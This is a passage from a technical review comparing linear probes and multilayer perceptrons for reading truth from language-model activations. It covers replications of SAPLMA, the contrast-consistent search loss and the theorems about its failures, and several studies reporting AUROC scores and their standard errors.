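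In June 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell had published results only for OPT-6.7b, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA and tested it on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model. They changed the method to use layers 52, 56 and 60, take the activation at the second-to-last token, and keep the best of ten training runs. They also added 10,000 statements about capitals. On affirmative statements from topics left out of training, accuracy ranged from 69% for elements to 97% for capitals, although the capitals topic overlaps heavily with the cities topic.

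They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In one version of the test, they trained the probes only on affirmative sentences about other topics. In another, they added the affirmative sentences from the test topic and negated sentences from the other of the two topics.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
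|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Facts, negated | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Facts, negated, after training with negations | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Companies, negated | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Companies, negated, after training with negations | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated fact the same label as the original and be right only about 18% of the time. A probe that labeled every negated sentence false would be right about half the time. The actual accuracies for facts fall between these two figures, which is consistent with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a probe can learn a feature that only correlates with truth.

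The results after training with negations are harder to interpret. For the test on facts, only about 3% of the training sentences were negated (550 about companies, alongside more than 16,000 affirmative sentences). The choice of layers may also have lowered accuracy. Layer 52 of 60 is proportionally about as deep as layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7b, where SAPLMA was almost ten points less accurate than at layer 16. More negated examples or a middle layer might have produced a better probe.

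Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, but they did not train a linear probe on the labels, so their results cannot show whether the hidden layers made the problem with negation better or worse.

### More plausible false statements

Servedio and colleagues first tried to reproduce the original results. Using Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and 20 training runs per layer, they got 82.8% accuracy for Llama-2-7b at layer 16 and 71.1% for OPT-6.7b at layer 20, almost exactly the published figures. At each of the other layers, average accuracy was within about two percentage points of the original.

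They objected mainly to the dataset, where random swaps of table values had produced absurd sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A language model would rarely write such a sentence, and a classifier might label it false just because it is odd.

Servedio and colleagues therefore built false statements that the model itself found plausible. They measured plausibility with perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token of a sentence a high probability. For each true statement, they:

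1. filled the template with every alternative value in the dataset and computed the perplexity of each resulting sentence;
2. dropped the fact unless the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, on the assumption that the model otherwise did not know it;
3. kept only false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one;
4. drew one of these at random, favouring those with low perplexity.

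For instance, the original set had "Tantalum has the symbol Cs", and the new one has "Tantalum has the symbol Tm". The procedure left 1,570 sentences for Llama-2-7b and 1,602 for OPT-6.7b. It could not include the scientific facts, which did not come from a table. These are the accuracies for Llama-2-7b at layer 16, again with the test topic left out of training:

| Topic | Original test | New test, original training data | New test, new training data |
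|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
| Inventions | 88.5% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| Companies | 86.7% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| Animals | 78.8% | 58.4% | 63.2% |
| Chemical elements | 70.1% | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| Average of the five | 83.2% | 74.5% | 76.9% |

Accuracy fell by six to nine percentage points on average. For OPT-6.7b at layer 20, it fell from 71.9% on the same five topics to about 64% or 65%. For Llama with the original training data, nearly half of the fall comes from the animals topic, where the new test has just 116 sentences and a margin of error of about nine points.

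SAPLMA held up fairly well on the new sets. False statements in these sets often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a classifier that only detected unlikely text would have done badly. The probes still reached about 75%, which suggests they were also using something else. However, the second step removed facts that the model seemed not to know, which should have made the test easier. The plausible falsehoods may therefore have lowered the probes' scores more than the averages suggest.

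### Answers to trivia questions

SAPLMA did much worse when the model wrote the statements. Servedio and colleagues gave each model questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten full-sentence answers to each. GPT-4o mini marked each answer correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Llama-2-7b, for example, sometimes wrote "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and sometimes "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

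This gave about 5,000 sentences per model, from 14 quiz websites. The researchers trained SAPLMA on 13 of the sites and tested it on the other. The best average accuracy was 59.4% for Llama-2-7b, at layer 16, and 58.3% for OPT-6.7b. Adjusting the threshold did not help, and answers to questions from TruthfulQA and the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0 gave similar results. The probes had trained on the same kind of sentence, so the change of dataset cannot be the only cause of the poor accuracy.

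The researchers' selection of questions makes this a very demanding test. In an ordinary set of answers, a probe can do well just by recognizing hard questions, since the model usually gets those wrong. Here each question has about as many correct answers as wrong ones, so recognizing its difficulty doesn't help a probe tell them apart. The selection also leaves only facts the model is unsure about. SAPLMA might therefore do better on the full range of a model's answers, although part of that improvement would come from detecting difficulty.

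Servedio and colleagues found that three hidden layers were not enough for an MLP to reach high accuracy on these answers. They trained only MLPs, so their results don't show whether a linear probe would do any worse.

### What later papers call SAPLMA

Some later papers wrongly describe SAPLMA as a linear probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, write that it "trains a logistic probe", and they implement it as logistic regression on the last token of one layer. Of the 22 methods they compared for detecting false or unsupported answers, this version was one of the few that reliably beat chance. On one benchmark, HaluBench, its AUROC averaged 0.879 over 12 models. This is a good result for a linear probe, but not evidence about Azaria and Mitchell's MLP. The other method they single out, their own DRIFT, had the same average. It also uses logistic regression, but on the differences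 between layers.

Aiersilan uses "SAPLMA-style" for both a linear probe and an MLP with two hidden layers. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) correctly describes SAPLMA as an MLP but expands the acronym as "Self-Awareness Probe for Large Model Activations" and describes the input as an average over all tokens.

Even papers that use an MLP often change the original setup in ways that affect the score. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses two hidden layers and takes activations from the last layer by default. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests on Llama-2-7b, accuracy was 12 points lower at the last layer than at layer 16. *HD-NDEs* (2025) uses much wider hidden layers, with 1,024, 512 and 256 units, and trains for 20 epochs. It also splits each dataset at random, so the classifier is trained and tested on the same topics,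 which is much easier than the original task. Scores reported under the name SAPLMA are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same classifier, layer and split.

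## Contrast-consistent search with linear and nonlinear probes

SAPLMA learns from thousands of sentences that people have labelled true or false, so it can learn their labelling mistakes, and it cannot train on questions that nobody can answer yet. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without truth labels. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, so their probabilities should add up to one. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a language model other than truth would fit this pattern. How many do fit it depends on how flexible the probe is, so the choice between a linear probe and an MLP matters more here than it does with labels.

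### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Is Riga in Latvia? Yes" and "Is Riga in Latvia? No". Other tasks can use "positive" and "negative", or any two mutually exclusive answers. CCS runs the language model on both texts and takes the activation at the last token of each, written h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No". One of the two texts is true, but the probe gets no information about which.

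The two activations also differ for a reason that has nothing to do with Latvia, which is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Suppose one coordinate averages 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No". A probe could use this coordinate alone to give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and useless. Burns and colleagues try to prevent this by normalising the two halves separately:

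h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ is the average for all the "No" texts. After these means are subtracted, both halves average zero in every coordinate. The normalization also rescales the activations, which matters less. Later papers usually divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the whole step as removing the most salient difference between the halves.

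### The loss for one pair

The probe converts each normalised activation into a probability, p⁺ or p⁻, that the text is true. Burns and colleagues use a linear probe with a logistic output. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared sum on the left is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3, the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. Other outputs give:

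| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Both terms are necessary because a probe could minimize the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for every input, or the confidence term alone by outputting 0. With both terms, the lowest loss a probe can reach with the same output for every input is 0.20, at an output of 0.4.

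The loss also rewards confident outputs whether or not the language model is confident. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, points out that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01. A linear probe can do this just by making its weights larger, because the length of w sets its confidence, as *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) explains. The probe's outputs are therefore not good estimates of how sure the language model is.

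To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the example, the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although they give opposite answers. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues suggest finding out without labels by joining two statements from opposite groups with "and". The combined statement must be false, so the group CCS puts it in is the false one. In their experiments, they instead tried both assignments on the test set and kept the more accurate one. Accuracy can then never fall below 50%, and random guessing would average about 52% on 400 test questions.

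### How well linear CCS works

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | GPT-J | UnifiedQA | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 56.0% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 60.8% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
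| CCS | 61.7% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 78.1% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. When the prompt began with a series of absurd answers, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Logistic regression, which is also linear, did 12.5 points better than CCS. A good linear boundary therefore existed in these activations, and CCS often failed to find it. This gives little reason to use an MLP, whose advantage is that it can choose from more boundaries. The consistency term also doesn't seem to help CCS much to choose a boundary. The principal component method, which ignores consistency and takes the direction along which h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ varies most, came within about one point of CCS.

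A fair comparison between CCS and supervised probes also has to give both the same inputs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) notes that CCS uses activations from contrast pairs, while many supervised probes use activations from a token before any answer appears. Burns and colleagues met this condition by giving their logistic regression both activations from each pair.

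Another useful baseline is an untrained linear probe with random weights, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, adopt from Fabien Roger. Random linear probes average about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, well above the 50% one might expect. The choice of sign helps them, but most of their accuracy must come from how strongly the right answer shows up in the differences between paired activations. CCS and supervised probes both do better, but a CCS accuracy of 80% on such datasets would be only slightly better than that of an untrained probe.

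Removing the direction found by a CCS probe also leaves most of the information about truth in the activations. A CCS probe trained on several datasets together reached 92% accuracy on UnifiedQA. After its direction was removed, a new CCS probe still reached 91%. Repeating this gave 20 mutually perpendicular directions with only a slight decline in accuracy. Removing the difference of means instead, which requires labels, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression to about 50%. This removal gives the two classes the same average, but on some datasets a linear classifier can still be more than 50% accurate afterwards. An MLP might also have found information about truth in the remaining activations.

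Even linear CCS probes can overfit. Their loss on test questions is sometimes above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Their accuracy stays fairly high because, when a probe's two estimates for a contrast pair contradict each other, the more confident one is usually right.

### Why a flexible probe is riskier without labels

When a probe is trained with labels, picking up an irrelevant feature causes errors on the training data, which training then corrects. CCS uses no labels, so its loss does not provide this correction. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions.

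For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth, there is a probe that has the lowest possible loss and answers according to that feature. Let f = 1 for questions that have the feature and f = 0 for the rest, and define the probe by p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The consistency term is (f + 1 − f − 1)² = 0, and the confidence term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe's answer to each question is (f + f)/2 = f. If the feature is having an even number of letters, the probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters.

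Their other theorem starts from a probe that already exists, good or bad. Choose any new set of answers. Wherever the probe disagrees with them, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The probe now gives the new answers, and its loss is the same as before. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss, because the original one favours low probabilities. A pair of 0.4s costs 0.20 and a pair of 0.6s costs 0.40.)

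The theorems cover probes that can be any function. Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express these functions, or that training would find them. A large enough MLP can approximate almost any function of the activation, so the theorems apply to it as long as the activation contains the feature and indicates which half of the contrast pair it came from.

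The probe in the proof must give a high score to "Yes" texts with the feature and to "No" texts without it, and a low score to the other two kinds, which is the XOR problem again. A linear probe can solve it only if the language model has already combined the feature with the final word and stored the result, whereas an MLP can compute the combination itself from any feature. There is good reason to expect a language model to store this combination for truth, because it determines whether "Is Riga in Latvia? No" is a true text, and the model may need it to predict what comes next. It is less clear why a model would do the same with the number of letters.

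Normalisation also constrains a linear probe much more than an MLP. The simplest feature in the proof is f = 1 for every question, which gives the useless probe that only detects "Yes". After normalisation both halves average zero, so the average of w·h̃ + b is b on each of them. No linear probe can then give positive scores to one whole half and negative scores to the other. But equal averages don't stop an MLP. Suppose one coordinate has these values after normalisation:

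- "Yes" texts: −1, −1, 2
- "No" texts: 1, 1, −2

The halves have the same mean and the same standard deviation. Along the line, the order is "No", "Yes", "No", "Yes", so a single threshold cannot separate them. An MLP with four hidden units can compute

s = 2h̃ + 3 − 3·ReLU(h̃ + 1) + 3·ReLU(h̃ − 1)

Two of the units are needed for 2h̃. The construction gives exactly 1 for every "Yes" text and −1 for every "No" text, so the useless solution is possible again.

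The theorems still partly apply to linear probes, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the training questions into two non-empty groups when there are fewer activations than coordinates. As the amount of data grows, a linear probe loses this ability sooner than an MLP does.

### Linear probes that learned the wrong feature

Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, all with linear probes, to see which feature CCS finds in practice. In one, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla pairs of movie reviews ending in "positive" or "negative", and added "Banana" to half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half at random. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

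In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than anything about opinions. Matching is an XOR-type feature, so if a linear probe found it, the model must have computed it already. The "Banana" probes suggest that models store even fairly pointless combinations linearly.

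In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms: she dislikes capitalism, so she always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. Principal component analysis and clustering mostly still gave the right answers.

These results make it hard to argue that a linear probe is safe because it is simple. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They inserted the distractions on purpose, and without them CCS did well on the movie reviews. But somebody using CCS on questions they can't answer would have no easy way to notice a distraction already in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann add that further logical constraints would not solve the problem, because the probabilities that a statement is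 and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to one.

### The same loss with a linear probe and an MLP

Levinstein and Herrmann trained both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b with the CCS loss. They used the same statements as when they showed that SAPLMA fails on negation. Each contrast pair was a scientific fact or a statement about a company, together with its negation. The MLP had one hidden layer of 100 units. The paper gives detailed results only for the MLP, but their shorter account, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, also gives a range for the linear probes.

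| Probe | Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| MLP | 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| MLP | 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Linear | 52, 56 and 60 | 0.002 to 0.004 | 53% to 56% | not reported | not reported |

Both probes almost perfectly satisfied the loss but were nearly useless, because their accuracy was close to the 50% minimum. The best MLP was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best linear probe.

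Judging by their average outputs, the MLPs at layers 56 and 60 gave nearly every affirmative sentence a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0, even though only about half of each were true. This is the "Yes" detector that normalisation was supposed to rule out, and Levinstein and Herrmann confirm that normalisation failed to hide the negations from the MLPs. A linear probe cannot learn this solution cleanly, so the linear probes must have reached their low loss in another way. With 6,656 coordinates per activation and at most about 2,320 activations (1,160 pairs), they may have settled on an arbitrary division of the sentences.

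The experiment is a limited test of CCS in general because it covers one model and only its last layers, where SAPLMA also performed poorly. Marks and Tegmark's linear CCS probes did much better on LLaMA-2 models, at a much earlier layer (15 of 40 in the 13B model). An MLP trained at such a layer might also do better, but it could still learn to detect negations.

### Later studies

Hardly anyone has repeated this comparison. Burns and colleagues mention that "nonlinear projections can also work" but report no results for them. Scoville, Gao and colleagues point out in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) that the code Burns and colleagues published includes an MLP. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still lists CCS among linear probe methods and compares it with random, principal component and supervised probes.

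Scoville and colleagues come closest to a second comparison. They developed Glia, a family of label-free methods built around an MLP with two hidden layers. In one test, they replaced Glia's loss with the CCS loss. The task was to decide whether legal contracts contain certain kinds of clause. The scores are F1, which combines the share of detected clauses that are real with the share of real clauses detected.

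| Probe | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CCS | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Glia with the CCS loss | 92.1 | 69.6 |
| Glia | 93.4 | 80.1 |
| Glia without rewritten answers | 86.5 | 75.7 |
| Glia with a single probe | 93.1 | 70.4 |

With the CCS loss, the MLP scored 23 points above linear CCS on Mistral and 18 points above it on Llama. These gains can't be attributed to the hidden layers alone, because Glia differs from linear CCS in other ways too. It replaces the answers "Yes" and "No" with descriptions such as "License granted" and "No license granted", which give the language model much more information. It trains nine probes and keeps the most confident one. It also computes both probabilities with a softmax, which makes them add up to one, so the consistency term is always zero.

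Removing either the rewritten answers or the extra probes from Glia did not bring its score down to that of linear CCS, so neither feature alone explains the whole difference. Scoville and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the MLP by replacing it with a linear probe and keeping everything else in Glia the same. Their result still shows that an MLP trained without labels can sometimes find the intended answer, although Levinstein and Herrmann's MLPs, which had to separate true from false statements, did not.

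## Direct comparisons on supplied statements

Five studies have compared linear probes and MLPs trained with truth labels on the same activations. In four of them, the model reads statements or answers supplied by someone else. The fifth uses models' own answers to reading-comprehension questions and helps explain when an MLP does worse. The difference in AUROC is mostly 0.01 or less. The MLP did somewhat better on medical answers, but it often did worse in two studies. Most of these tests are too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.01.

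### Twelve near-ties

Aiersilan published the most complete set of scores. The study covers three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their weights compressed to 4 bits each so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. Each of the four datasets has 400 items, about half of them true:

- TruthfulQA questions with a right or a wrong answer
- HaluEval questions, each with a passage of evidence and either the right answer or a wrong one written by a language model
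- FEVER claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes
- synthetic statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets

The linear probe is a single logistic layer. The MLP has two hidden layers, with 256 and 64 units, and uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Each probe used 280 items for training, 40 for validation, and 80 for testing. The scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

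| Dataset | Model | Linear AUROC | MLP AUROC | AUROC gain | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0 | −1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 0.904 | 0.908 | +0.004 | +2.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 0.915 | 0.925 | +0.010 | +2.5 |
| HaluEval | Llama | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 | −0.8 |
| HaluEval | Mistral | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0 | +0.4 |
| HaluEval | Qwen | 0.997 | 0.998 | +0.001 | −0.4 |
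| FEVER | Llama | 0.955 | 0.953 | −0.002 | +0.5 |
| FEVER | Mistral | 0.960 | 0.959 | −0.001 | 0 |
| FEVER | Qwen | 0.921 | 0.927 | +0.006 | +3.3 |
| Synthetic | Llama | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | +5.5 |
| Synthetic | Mistral | 0.998 | 0.999 | +0.001 | +6.2 |
| Synthetic | Qwen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | +2.9 |

The AUROC gains average less than 0.002. Lee and colleagues also found a gap of at most 0.002 between the two kinds of probe. Aiersilan takes each probe's score from its own best layer, apparently chosen on the test items. This inflates both scores, probably by a similar amount. The ties don't depend on this choice, because the plots of AUROC by layer look almost the same for the two probes.

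The HaluEval half of the table provides little evidence about nonlinear structure, because the linear probe scores at least 0.997 and an MLP has almost no room to improve. The task may also be easy for reasons unrelated to truth. A single first-layer measure of how widely attention spreads over the text, taken at the end of the answer, separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the passage when the passage supports the answer. But a first layer can hardly check a fact, so differences in length or wording may explain much of the result.

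The synthetic set has 400 items but comes from only 78 facts, with one true and one false statement for each, or 156 statements in all. Unless Aiersilan varied the wording or the wrong answers, most test items have an exact copy in the training data, and a probe could label them correctly by memorizing the copies. The six results for TruthfulQA and FEVER, where the gain averages 0.003, are more informative.

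### Why accuracy can differ when AUROC does not

On the synthetic facts, the MLP's accuracy is three to six points higher than the linear probe's, but their AUROCs differ by at most 0.001. As with the Llama scores discussed earlier, the accuracy gap comes from the 0.5 threshold, which affects accuracy but not AUROC.

The published F1 scores suggest that the linear probes scored false statements too high for the threshold used. The linear probe for Llama had an accuracy of 0.933, or 16 errors in the 240 test classifications from the three runs. If all 16 were false statements labelled "true", the F1 score would be about 240/(240 + 16) = 0.938, which matches the published figure. If all 16 were true statements labelled "false", it would be about 208/(208 + 16) = 0.929. The same calculation for Mistral and Qwen also suggests that the errors were mostly false statements labelled "true". A higher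 threshold would have removed nearly all of the linear probes' errors.

Short training is a likely cause. Aiersilan's 30 passes through 280 examples, in batches of 128, give only 90 updates, each of which moves a weight or the offset b by roughly 0.001. The linear probe therefore had little time to centre its scores on 0.5. An MLP's output can shift faster because weights in three layers change together. Choosing the threshold on the 40 validation items would have been a simple check.

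On the other three datasets, the accuracy gaps range from −1.2 to +3.3 points. One item out of 80 equals 1.25 points, so the largest gap is fewer than three items.

### How much of a gap could be chance

The standard error of an AUROC is the typical size of its chance error. A common approximation is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUROC, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false test statements. Q₁ is the probability that two random true statements both score above one random false one, which is roughly A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random true statement scores above two random false ones, roughly 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.91 and 40 statements of each kind, Q₁ is 0.835, Q₂ is 0.867 and A² is 0.828, so

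SE² = [0.082 + 39 × 0.0068 + 39 × 0.0390] / 1,600 = 0.00117

The standard error is therefore about 0.034, and a 95% confidence interval would run from 0.84 to 0.98. For an AUROC of 0.80 on 200 statements, the same approximation gives a standard error of 0.031, which matches the interval of 0.74 to 0.86 that Mishra and colleagues got by repeatedly resampling their test set.

When both probes use the same test statements, the amount of this error that cancels depends on r, the correlation between the two AUROCs across possible test sets. The standard error of the gap is SE × √(2(1 − r)). The table shows the effect of r at an AUROC of 0.91. Its last column gives the number of test statements needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01.

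| Correlation r | Standard error of the gap, 80 statements | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different test statements) | 0.048 | about 15,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | about 1,500 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | about 150 |

None of the studies reports r, but it seems to be very high in Aiersilan's results, because the six gaps on TruthfulQA and FEVER have a standard deviation of only 0.005. Still, 80 statements are too few to detect a gain of 0.01 reliably for any one model and dataset. The average of the six gaps, 0.003, is a more precise estimate and makes a general gain of 0.01 on these two datasets look unlikely. The gaps are not fully independent, though, because the three models processed the same statements.

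### A larger test with simple statements

Haller and colleagues ran a much larger test. They rebuilt SAPLMA with its original three hidden layers, then replaced the network with a single linear layer and changed nothing else. They split the 6,084 statements in Azaria and Mitchell's True-False set into six parts and tested on each part after training on the other five. Each part mixed the topics, so a probe tested on statements about cities had trained on other statements about cities. This made the task easier than Azaria and Mitchell's, in which the test topic was new.

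On the unaltered statements, both probes of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The exact scores appear only in a plot, but the MLP's best AUROC for this model across four datasets was 0.98, so its gain over the linear probe on the True-False set was at most about 0.02. At this sample size, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.003, so the test was large enough to detect a gain of 0.01.

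Haller and colleagues then added typos to the statements, changed their word order or translated them, and trained new probes on each altered version. As the text became less familiar to Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of both probes fell at nearly the same rate.

For Google's Gemma-3-4B, Haller and colleagues estimated a decline of 0.00 in the linear probe's AUROC on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00, while their estimates for the MLP varied. The linear probe most likely failed to train and was at chance throughout, since its AUROC stayed the same under every alteration. They trained both probes with a learning rate of 0.01 and do not mention rescaling the activations. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* notes that logistic regression converges extremely slowly without such rescaling. A comparison on this Gemma model could therefore show a large advantage for the MLP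 only because the linear probe was badly trained.

### Gains on medical answers

The largest average gain is on medical questions. Mishra and colleagues took 500 exam questions, paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles (textbook, patient's question, clinical note and informal online post). They asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and recorded the activations from just before the reply. They trained the probes only on activations for the textbook versions of 400 questions, which gave 800 examples. The linear probe was logistic regression, and the MLP had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units.

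Mishra and colleagues tested the probes in every style on the 100 questions left out of training, and the MLP's AUROC was on average 0.037 higher than the linear probe's. An earlier version of the test used all 500 questions for the three styles other than textbook, including the 400 whose textbook versions were in the training data. The average gain was then 0.023. The MLP's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from memorized facts, since the gain was smaller when the test included facts from the training data.

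Part of the advantage does come from the choice of baseline. Mishra and colleagues also tested the difference of means, which did better than logistic regression on clinical notes. These are the averages over the four models in the earlier test:

| Style | Logistic regression | Difference of means | MLP | Gain over logistic regression | Gain over the better linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
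| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.807 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.766 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.743 | +0.039 | +0.012 |
| Informal | 0.723 | 0.690 | 0.738 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.724 | 0.763 | +0.023 | +0.016 |

The multilayer perceptron's average gain falls from 0.023 to 0.016 when it is compared with the better linear probe for each style. On the 100 new questions, the difference of means was 0.070 better than logistic regression on clinical notes. Using it as the baseline for that style would also reduce the average gain there, from 0.037 to about 0.02.

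Mishra and colleagues conclude that the MLP adds nothing meaningful, because its confidence interval overlapped the linear probe's in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. The exception was Llama-3-8B on clinical notes, where the gain was 0.059 in the earlier test. This standard is very strict. With 200 test statements and an AUROC near 0.80, two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches about 0.12, so a gain of 0.037 could not have met it. If r is 0.9, a direct test of the difference would require less than a quarter of that gap. The MLP also scored higher on average in all four styles. A small gain of about 0.02 seems more likely than none, although it still needs a direct test.

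### Where the MLP did worse

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, linear probes outperformed MLPs. The study used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and eight sets of 500 to 1,736 claims, on subjects such as disputed borders, politics, films and corporate lobbying. Each prompt told the model to support or refute a claim, and the label was "true" if the model was told to support a true claim or refute a false one. This is the XOR pattern that can favour an MLP.

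The linear probes' higher accuracy suggests that the models had already combined the claim and the instruction in a form that a linear probe could use. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves and does not describe the MLP's size or training, so readers cannot tell how much less accurate the MLP was or whether better tuning would have eliminated the difference.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* shows in more detail how an MLP can underperform a linear probe. Three models answered questions about a passage in English, Hindi or Hinglish, here Hindi sentences with many content words, such as nouns and verbs, replaced by English ones. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. The study trained logistic regression and an MLP with 64 hidden units on activations from before and after each answer. The last two columns give the MLP's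 AUROC minus the linear probe's.

| Model | Language | Faithful answers | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 86.4% | +0.001 | +0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | 24.2% | +0.005 | +0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hinglish | 24.4% | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 60.9% | +0.030 | +0.009 |
| Mistral-7B | Hindi | 0.8% | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Mistral-7B | Hinglish | under 1% | −0.194 | −0.011 |
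| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 81.5% | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hindi | 3.3% | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hinglish | 5.9% | −0.006 | −0.004 |

The MLP did worse than the linear probe in every condition where fewer than 6% of answers were faithful. It did slightly better in the other ten comparisons, though only two of those gains were above 0.01. Mistral gave only 17 faithful answers to the 2,242 Hindi questions. Because the study used three-fold cross-validation, each Mistral probe for Hindi had about 11 faithful answers to train on, which is very few for an MLP with over 260,000 parameters.

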